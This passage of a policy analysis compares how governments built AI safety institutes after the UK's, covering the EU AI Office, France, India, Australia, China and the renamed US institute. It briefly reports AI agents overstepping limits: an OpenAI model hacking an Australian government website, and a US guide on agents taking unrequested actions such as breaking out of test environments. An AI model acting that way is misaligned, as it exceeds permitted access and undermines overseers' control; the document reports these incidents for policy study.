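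The mission statement made this possible by admitting "government mandated offices" as well as safety institutes. Writers soon dropped the distinction. TIME and Jackson reported that Kenya was taking part with an AI safety institute, and Seah and colleagues also refer to the Kenyan participants as one. Kenya therefore got the label by joining the network, without having to announce an institute first.

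For the exercise on agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud and the simulated tools to go with them. Some tasks mentioned the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa, which Singapore's team replaced with Airtel and Airtel Money for the Hindi version. Kenyan participants also helped to analyse the cyber tests. This local knowledge is useful to the other members, since a tester in London would be unlikely to think of fraud that relies on M-Pesa. But Kenya is not on the Australian government's list of those who attended the directors' meeting that same month, so it may have been less involved in decisions about the network's future.

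The dates also limit how much the network can explain, since the United States, Japan and Canada had promised their institutes before the Seoul statement. The San Francisco meeting may well have served as a deadline for Canada and South Korea, which opened their institutes that month, but both governments would probably have kept their promises anyway.

Australia is a more likely case of pressure from within the network. Araujo and colleagues did not count it among the jurisdictions with an institute in October 2024, but it joined the network the following month. By July 2026 it had an institute, through which it contributed to the joint guidance, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Australian officials may have felt out of place as members without an institute. They had also taken part in two joint exercises and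 run tests themselves, so they knew better than most founders what work such an institute would do.

The network gives its members a stronger reason to hire testers than to found an institute with a particular name. The members that led the exercises had the most say over which questions, languages and software everyone used. Singapore has a small institute at a university, but it designed the language tests, ran them for all the other members and led the analysis. A government that sends only diplomats can keep its seat, but it will mostly use methods that others chose.

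## Which governments altered the design or rejected it?

The European Union put its testers inside a regulator that can fine companies. France and India spread the work across existing organisations, and Australia set up a small branch in a ministry. In public, these governments explain their choices by citing their own laws, summit commitments and local risks, and rarely mention what the earlier institutes' tests had achieved.

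| Body | Announced | Structure | Staff or funding | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Part of the European Commission | More than 140 staff, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) | Enforcing the AI Act |
| India's institute | 30 January 2025 | Hub in a ministry, with companies and research institutions as partners | Unclear | Safe use of AI, with a focus on Indian risks |
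| France's INESIA | 31 January 2025 | Four existing public bodies | Unclear | Public trust and national security |
| Australia's institute | 25 November 2025 | Branch of the industry ministry | A$29.9 million over four years | Summit commitments and advice to regulators |

### The EU already had a law to enforce

In February 2024, the European Commission (2024), the EU's executive, published its decision to found the AI Office. The UK institute released its first results three months later, so the EU's reason for choosing a stronger design can't have been that the British one had proved too weak.

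The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit, and negotiators reached a political agreement on it in December 2023. Sunak, by contrast, had wanted to understand the technology before writing laws. The Act imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, so the EU needed a body to check compliance. A research body like Britain's could have tested the models but not enforced the duties.

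In the EU, the Commission itself imposes the fines for general-purpose models, as it already does for the largest online platforms. The EU could have left enforcement to its 27 member states, as it did with data protection. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this fragmentation slowed enforcement of the data protection rules, and that critics accuse some national authorities of spending too little on it.

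The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and build on one another. Suppose a company sells a model in Europe and researchers report that it helps people break into power stations. The Office can first demand documents, such as model reports and a summary of the training data. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office's scientific panel raises an alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The company then has to give the testers access, which can include the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. If they find a serious risk, the Office can order the company to reduce it or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

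The Office may talk to the company before evaluating a model or ordering any measures. If the company promises to deal with the risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph traces this procedure to EU competition law. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

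With these powers, the Office doesn't depend on developers' consent as the British institute does. But developers don't need the Office's approval before launching a model, and an order to withdraw one comes after customers have started using it. The UK institute can see a model earlier if the developer agrees.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers, reportedly including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office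 had been very cooperative until then. No compulsory evaluation or fine has been made public yet.

The Office has few people to do the testing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, put the number at more than 40, most with a technical background, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Both figures are well below the roughly 90 specialists at the UK institute in September 2025.

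Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 to the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together had 71 people. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

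The power to fine also brings political trouble. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers early, because the first months would shape enforcement for years. A testing institute without enforcement powers gives Washington less to object to, but the UK institute still lost access in September 2026.

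### France put four existing bodies under one name

France launched its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. Its four members are LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE, 2025); ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science research institute; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads INESIA with the government's enterprise directorate, according to Indiplomacy.

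This structure gave France experienced testers from the first day, whereas Britain had to build its team from almost nothing. LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. But testing a translation program is different from finding out whether a frontier model can help make a weapon. The four organisations may also react slowly because each has its own managers and duties, a problem the Japanese institute complained of in its own case.

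Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, said that INESIA would help people use AI with confidence. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) gives the same purpose and calls the institute a first in Europe. The UK institute was almost 15 months old by then and the AI Office about a year old, so the claim could be true only of national institutes inside the EU. The omission of Britain suggests that France was not trying to borrow its prestige, though France could still have copied the UK institute while claiming to be first.

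INESIA opened ten days before France hosted the AI summit in Paris, which gave France, like South Korea the year before, an obvious reason to have an institute by then. There was little public debate about its design, perhaps because ministers were only coordinating existing bodies. Araujo and colleagues had already counted France among the jurisdictions with an institute in October 2024, which suggests that INESIA was partly a new name for work already under way. Its most visible work since opening has been in the network's joint exercises.

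### India debated foreign models and then moved slowly

Indian writers examined foreign institutes before their government announced its own. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) compared national approaches, and Tech Policy Press's *India's AI Safety Institute* drew lessons for India from institutes abroad. Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, made the most pointed case against copying.

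*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) reports that supporters of an Indian institute hoped it would give poorer countries a voice in global norms and provide technical skills that the government lacked. Sceptics in industry and the ministries feared another bureaucracy in a crowded field and asked whether India was considering an institute only because "the 'West' wants it". Chaudhuri also reports that in earlier international talks, some negotiators considered access to computing power at least as important as safety, which they saw as the main concern of Britain and the United States.

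Chaudhuri asked why India should follow any existing model. He pointed out that India already regulated digital services in its own way, by writing privacy protections into the software of its public systems. For AI, he proposed a shared laboratory at a leading technology university or a centre for social projects, and wrote that it "does not even need to be called an institute". Researchers from Kenya, Nauru or Germany could work there on farming, water or health, using cheap computing power and open models adapted to local data. Ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

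His argument is strongest on priorities, because a country with many languages and a shortage of computing power has problems that a British test of cyberattacks doesn't address. But the laboratory he describes would mostly build useful applications, and he says little about who would test a powerful foreign model before millions of Indians used it. Part of the scepticism he reports also rested on a mistaken view of the British institute. Many sceptics thought of the existing institutes as "essentially rule-making bodies", but the British one could not make rules for anyone.

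The government announced its institute four months after the essay, as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. A hub in the electronics ministry is meant to work with companies and research institutions across the country. This resembles the physical centre with outside connections that Chaudhuri had suggested, but it is also an obvious arrangement for a large country whose experts work in many universities. The institute was also meant to focus on Indian languages and data. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in an interview around the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 that the country's approach was distinctive for its attention to local risks, such as deepfakes of women and threats to children and the elderly, according to EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*.

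Modi spoke of the institute as launched in January 2025. But in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said its "formal constitution" was still to come. According to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026), he told a conference that the mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and would add more once the institute formally existed. At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced any safety benchmarks of its own. India had by then taken 20 months, compared with about six months from announcement to opening in South Korea.

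Chaudhuri had also become impatient. In autumn 2026 he wrote in *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, published in the Hindustan Times, that no Indian body was dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users, and that the ministry had advertised the director's post only in May. He wanted the institute to start work at once so that India could check models in its own languages, test systems for its armed forces and bring evidence to negotiations on standards.

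He now called the British institute probably the most capable in the world and mentioned its partnerships with AI companies. He still wanted an Indian institute with Indian priorities, and warned against placing it inside a ministry. But model testing, a small part of his 2024 proposal, had become the main purpose. He justified this by citing the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents and the risk that others would write the rules, but didn't cite any findings from the British tests.

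### Australia had two years to watch

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit, and had the best opportunity of these governments to learn from the others. By then, the first joint British and American test reports were a year old, and Australian testers had already taken part in the network's exercises.

Campaigners had asked for an institute since 2023, and hundreds of experts and public figures repeated the call in March 2025. Their statement on the day of the announcement, EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), measures the British institute by its size, as Japan's prime minister did a month later, and mentions its budget and number of technical staff. They also asked for a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley who could negotiate access to models.

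In 2024 the Australian government had announced an advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI, but the institute replaced it. Australia moved from preparing binding rules to setting up a body without powers, which suggests it had not concluded that voluntary testing was too weak. The government justified the change by saying that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination already applied to AI, and that the institute would help the regulators responsible for them.

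*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is a set of internal papers that the Australian government released under freedom of information law. In them, civil servants told ministers that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to international cooperation as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations. They also looked ahead to the network's meeting in San Diego, nine days after the announcement. The legible parts don't mention any result from a foreign institute, but officials blacked out long passages, some of which may deal with other countries.

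The institute is a branch of the department and has four teams. One tracks new risks and actual harms, one tests models, one advises agencies, and one handles relations with regulators and follows up on what they do. The institute has no statutory powers. It doesn't advise the public directly, because the National AI Centre, another government body, passes its findings to businesses. The department planned to recruit through ordinary public-service procedures. It aimed to have its own equipment for testing frontier models by the end of April 2026.

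Industry minister Tim Ayres announced A$29.9 million for the institute, about A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, puts the British budget at A$120 million a year, 16 times as much. She reports that senator David Pocock asked Ayres in a committee hearing why Australia was spending so little. Ayres replied that the institute was "set up much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", within the relevant department. His comparison, which was about the institutes' place in government, shows that officials had looked at the earlier institutes, but not whether those institutes' tests had worked.

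Australia's AI Safety Institute now has technical specialists, works with the country's signals intelligence and national science agencies, and has signed memorandums with frontier AI companies. In May 2026 it agreed with the UK institute to share information on frontier models and make staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Most of what Australia learns from Britain about running an institute will therefore come after it decided to found one, as it did for the United States.

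### China's association of existing bodies

Chaudhuri wrote in September 2024 that the Chinese government was reportedly considering an institute. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese organisations introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association instead. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

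The Chinese association looks most like France's INESIA, since both bring together organisations that already had their own researchers and tests. But the French prime minister's office leads INESIA, whereas the Chinese association is a coalition whose exact relationship with the government is unclear to outsiders. Several members are state institutions, so it isn't independent of the state. A foreign official who receives a warning from the association can't be sure whether it comes from a few professors or from the Chinese government. The British institute doesn't have this problem because it is part of the government.

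China's association does part of the British institute's work. It gives foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to, and its members can evaluate models, but it has no known central testing team like Britain's. Its name gives development equal weight with safety. China is outside the network of institutes, so a desire to join can't easily explain why the association exists.

### Governments that founded none

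Studying only the adopters makes the British design look more popular than it is. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, nine, including Britain, have joined the network, and India and China have announced bodies outside it. The other 17 agreed with the declaration's account of the danger but have done neither. Many have few AI researchers and no frontier developer, so they may never have seriously considered an institute.

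Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but stayed out of the network. Chaudhuri reads the statement as, in essence, a commitment by its signatories to invest in safety institutes at home. But Germany and Italy have good reason to rely on the AI Office, which can demand access to a model on behalf of the whole EU, while a German or Italian institute would have to ask for it. If this was their reason, they made a sensible choice between two designs and were not simply slow to copy the UK.

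France had the same option and still launched INESIA. It was about to host a summit, had a frontier developer in Mistral, and could use existing staff. Pressure, industrial policy and cost could therefore explain why France chose differently at least as well as any judgement on British results could. Governments rarely publish their reasons for not doing something, so it is hard to say more about Germany and Italy.

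### Would worse results in Britain have changed anything?

A government that learns from an earlier institute should decide differently if that institute's record is different. Even if the British tests had clearly failed by 2025, the EU would still have needed someone to enforce the AI Act, France would still have had LNE and its cybersecurity agency, and India would still have had its languages and its suspicion of Western templates. Australia might have hesitated, because its minister had cited Britain and Canada as examples to follow, but it also had three summit declarations to honour.

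Most of the departures from the UK design therefore reflect domestic conditions. Legal tradition best explains the EU's AI Office, since even its procedure for settling cases comes from older EU law. France used organisations it already funded. In India, industrial policy and the wish to speak for poorer countries shaped the debate, although the slow start may reflect an overloaded ministry. Funding limits what the Australian institute can do but does not explain its lack of powers, since writing a law costs little compared with employing a team of testers.

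These choices can still be good ones, even though the governments did not base them on British results. A government that fits an institute to its own laws and staff may do better than one that copies the British team without a similar budget.

Australia changed its design once, after an OpenAI model hacked one of its government websites. The hack became public in September 2026, and the information the model reached was not sensitive personal data, according to Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. Dependence on foreign companies had already become a sore point that summer, when American export controls cut Australian researchers off from the most advanced models, as the Australian Academy of Science complained in *To make AI work for Australia’s interests, we must invest*.

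On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that the government would legislate binding rules for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties".

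The institute would supply the technical expertise and the regulator would impose the penalties. Australia would keep the British separation between testing and enforcement, which the EU gave up, but would no longer rely on the companies' consent. Developers might speak more openly to an institute that can't fine them, but not if it passes everything it learns to a regulator that can. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the models the law would cover.

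## What did the others do when the UK and the US changed course?

The UK and the US both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, while Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada kept it. A government that mainly wanted to resemble the leaders should have dropped it too. The four unchanged names are therefore evidence against imitation, though weak, because keeping a name takes no effort. The institutes' later work is a better guide. Japan has turned towards security testing, but about a year after Britain and partly for reasons of its own.

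| Date | Institute | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK | Becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | Becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new mission |
| April 2026 | US | One director leaves after four days and another takes over |
| June 2026 | US | White House officials halt its public model assessments; a House committee backs a bill to make it permanent |
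| July 2026 | UK | Moves to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| July 2026 | US | The second director resigns |
| October 2026 | US | Becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

### Britain changed one word and kept most of the work

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the UK's change of course on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The government wanted the institute to concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech.

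Britain announced its institute's new name days after the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the final statement and Vice President JD Vance had put growth ahead of safety. The United States renamed its own institute four months later, so Britain can't have copied the American name, but it may have chosen a word that the new administration would like.

The institute's work changed less than its name. Its first published results, in May 2024, had already covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology and left out bias. After the renaming, it kept studying subjects that have little to do with security. In December 2025 it reported that nearly a tenth of people in the UK used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week. The same month, the journal Science published the institute's study of political persuasion, which found that extra training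 could make language models up to 51 percent more persuasive but also less accurate. The Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI under human control, began five months after the renaming. A foreign government that copied the emphasis of the Munich announcement would have narrowed its institute's work more than Britain did.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, oversees it. In 2023 Hogarth had reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the move put the institute about as close to the head of government as its predecessor had been. The institute has continued to publish, and released its results on GPT-6 Astra two months after the move.

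### Washington rewrote the mission

The American change of June 2025 went further. *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, from the American engineering society ASME, quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute was now to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate it. It would also examine foreign AI systems and represent the United States in international discussions. The administration had already cancelled plans to send institute staff to the Paris summit in February.

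NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's own page, listed these main tasks in November 2026:

- write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence in the latter;
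- guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The tests of dangerous capabilities therefore continued after the change of president. The list no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination, privacy or watermarking, three subjects on which the Biden White House wanted guidance in 2023. The US also kept cooperating with Britain, and NIST lists a joint exercise the two institutes carried out under their new names.

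Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new mission. Its president, Brad Carson, thought it showed an understanding that innovation and security belong together, and said the challenge for lawmakers was to give the institute enough resources and authority.

Other governments could copy less of the American change than of the British one. One of the US institute's tasks is to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which no foreign institute could take on. A government that wanted to follow both countries would also have had to choose between them, because Britain now stressed security while the United States stressed standards, innovation and competition with China.

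### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns left as CAISI director in April 2026 after four days, when the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him that month and resigned in July.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already considering candidates for the permanent post. He was still doing both jobs in November, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News published. Even if Fall's departure was planned, the institute had no permanent director while other officials were deciding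 how much of its work to take over.

That contest had become public in June, when Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Trump's 2 June order on AI testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in evaluating models. Others in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

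OpenAI told officials that the institute's powers were worth preserving. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow new products. The institute kept testing models internally. But the White House had made it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a national security memo published in early June left it out of a section on AI threats.

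The institute has published some work since the reported halt, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it also wrote that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". The NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported halt. On 16 October the institute also published a guide with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide sets out ten practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, such as breaking out of a test environment. These include restricting an agent's network access and being able to shut it down quickly.

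Neither publication shows how a new US model performed in the American institute's tests, so other governments that want to learn from the institute now have less to study.

In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 3 August five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration about its restrictions on who may use advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* says they called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days and wanted Congress to write the rules into law.

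The White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the institute. Its cyber office also declined to release key documents on the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act.

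### Congress considers making the institute permanent

About two weeks after the reports of the halt, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to put the institute into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The American name would then include "security", as the British one does, though the sponsors may simply have wanted words that fit the existing initials, CAISI.

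The bill's $20 million a year would run from 2027 to 2032. At the committee meeting on 25 June, Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the funding before the bill went further.

A law would make the institute harder to abolish, but it might not have prevented the events of 2026, because a president can also pressure the director of a permanent body. To protect the public reports, Congress would have to require the institute to publish them.

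The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several early plans. House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs opposed one because they wanted to keep the subject for themselves.

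None of these plans is specifically about the institute. Obernolte's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats, and he would then have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority. The unanimous vote in June suggests he could still find support.

### A third name and a closer White House

The institute got its third name from Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told agencies across the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the order changes no statute and that the two terms mean the same for now. On social media, Trump called anyone who still used the old term "THE ENEMY".

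The institute's mission hardly changed with its name. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about one of the university's partners, gives the mission sentence under the second name. The current version only replaces "AI" with "SI" (superintelligence). Other governments had no reason to follow this change. Outside Washington, superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human abilities, so the term would have poorly described their institutes' work.

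On 12 October CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

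The Associated Press report of 8 November described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages. The administration has not publicly explained who now decides what the institute tests.

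Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or have the institute soften its findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Defenders say an institute closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money.

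The defenders are right that distance had not given the institute much influence. Fall had been briefed on what Anthropic's models could do, and his staff seem to have tested one days before the June 2026 export ban. Yet Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president. The British example also supports the defenders' argument, since that institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister and it still publishes results that embarrass companies.

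In Washington, however, Cairncross was among the officials who told the institute to stop publishing, and under the reported plan its senior staff would answer to him and one other person. Closer ties have therefore already ended much of the institute's public work, while its regular budget is still $10 million. The defenders would have a much better case if the White House let the institute publish again and asked Congress for more money.

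### Four governments kept "safety"

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada did not announce a change of name after the UK's or the US's decision, and none is known to have explained why. Their later activities show more about their priorities than their names do.

| Government | What it did after February 2025 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ordered a large expansion in December 2025, planned tests for misuse of frontier models in March 2026, and called again for a stronger institute in July 2026 | Public anxiety about AI safety, a say in international rules, and later the danger of cyberattacks |
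| Singapore | Led joint tests of AI agents in July 2025, covering data leaks and fraud in nine languages | Better methods for testing agents |
| South Korea | Brought its AI Basic Act into force in January 2026, with the institute in Article 12 | A legal basis for promoting AI and building trust in it |
| Canada | Launched the Alignment Project with Britain in July 2025 | Research on keeping AI under human control |

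Japan is the most informative case. Its government borrowed the British name so literally that the institute's Japanese name is the English phrase "AI Safety Institute" spelled out in Japanese characters. Like Britain, Japan could have changed one word in the name and kept both the initials AISI and the web address.

Japan was evidently also still following what Britain did. Ten months after the UK institute was renamed, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set her target of 200 staff, on a par with the UK institute. Her government copied the staffing level but not the new name. This looks like a deliberate choice, although nobody has shown that officials ever discussed the name.

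South Korea's unchanged name means much less. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which has the institute's name in the title of an article, seven weeks before the Munich announcement, and changing that title would have required an amendment. Officials who preferred the new British name might have decided that changing one word didn't justify amending the law.

Singapore could easily have renamed its institute, which was an existing university centre with a new title, but it kept the title and its interest in languages. The exercise tested agents that could send money and read private files, and fraud and data leaks are obvious dangers of such agents. Its attention to fraud therefore does not necessarily mean that Singapore was following Britain, which had just emphasised fraud among other crimes.

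Canada's institute was three months old when Britain renamed its own. Canada then joined a British project on human control of AI, a topic from the older safety agenda. Canada therefore continued to work closely with Britain without adopting the emphasis of the Munich announcement.

Some evidence points the other way, because all four governments belong to the network, whose members accepted a shared name without "safety" in December 2025. They may have found the new name accurate for joint work on testing methods, or thought it unwise to argue with the two most influential members. Either way, they did not make the same change at home.

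Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name and five months after the United States had replaced it with "standards". Australia was founding a new institute and had no old name to protect, so it could have copied either change.

Australia may still have copied the original British design. Its officials justified their institute by citing declarations from the summits that began at Bletchley, and the industry minister still called the British body a safety institute. The old name had become the general term for such bodies, so a government could use it to show what kind of institute it meant. The name has not kept Australia from working on security, which was the subject of its May 2026 agreement with the UK institute.

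### Security work had other causes

Some of the other institutes' turn to security started before Britain's in February 2025, so Britain's change can't explain all of it. The network's second joint exercise, which members presented at the Paris summit days before the Munich announcement, already included cyberattacks. Japan and South Korea had supplied translations for those tests.

The models' cyber skills then grew quickly, as the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed in April 2026, and this gave every government a stronger reason to worry. Japan's cabinet cited the danger of cyberattacks when it called for a stronger institute in July 2026. This was three months after Anthropic announced Mythos and 17 months after Britain renamed its institute, so the timing fits a response to the models much better than a response to the renaming.

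The other institutes have not always waited for the leaders, either. By January 2026, Japan AISI had guidance on its website for dealing with AI incidents, which assumes that some are inevitable. The American institute's guide on incidents with AI agents appeared nine months later. Both refer to the general guide to handling computer security incidents from NIST, an American agency, and extend it to problems specific to AI, such as an agent that behaves uncontrollably.

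Japan still paid attention to its peers. In March 2026, before Mythos appeared, its institute had pointed to the tests that Britain and the United States were doing with private companies. Their example helps explain why Japan wanted to work with the companies on security testing, though growing cyber capabilities can explain why it wanted more of that testing in the first place.

None of the four governments is known to have renamed its institute in spring 2025 and narrowed its work to security before the models had become much more dangerous. Doing so would have been a clear case of following the leader.
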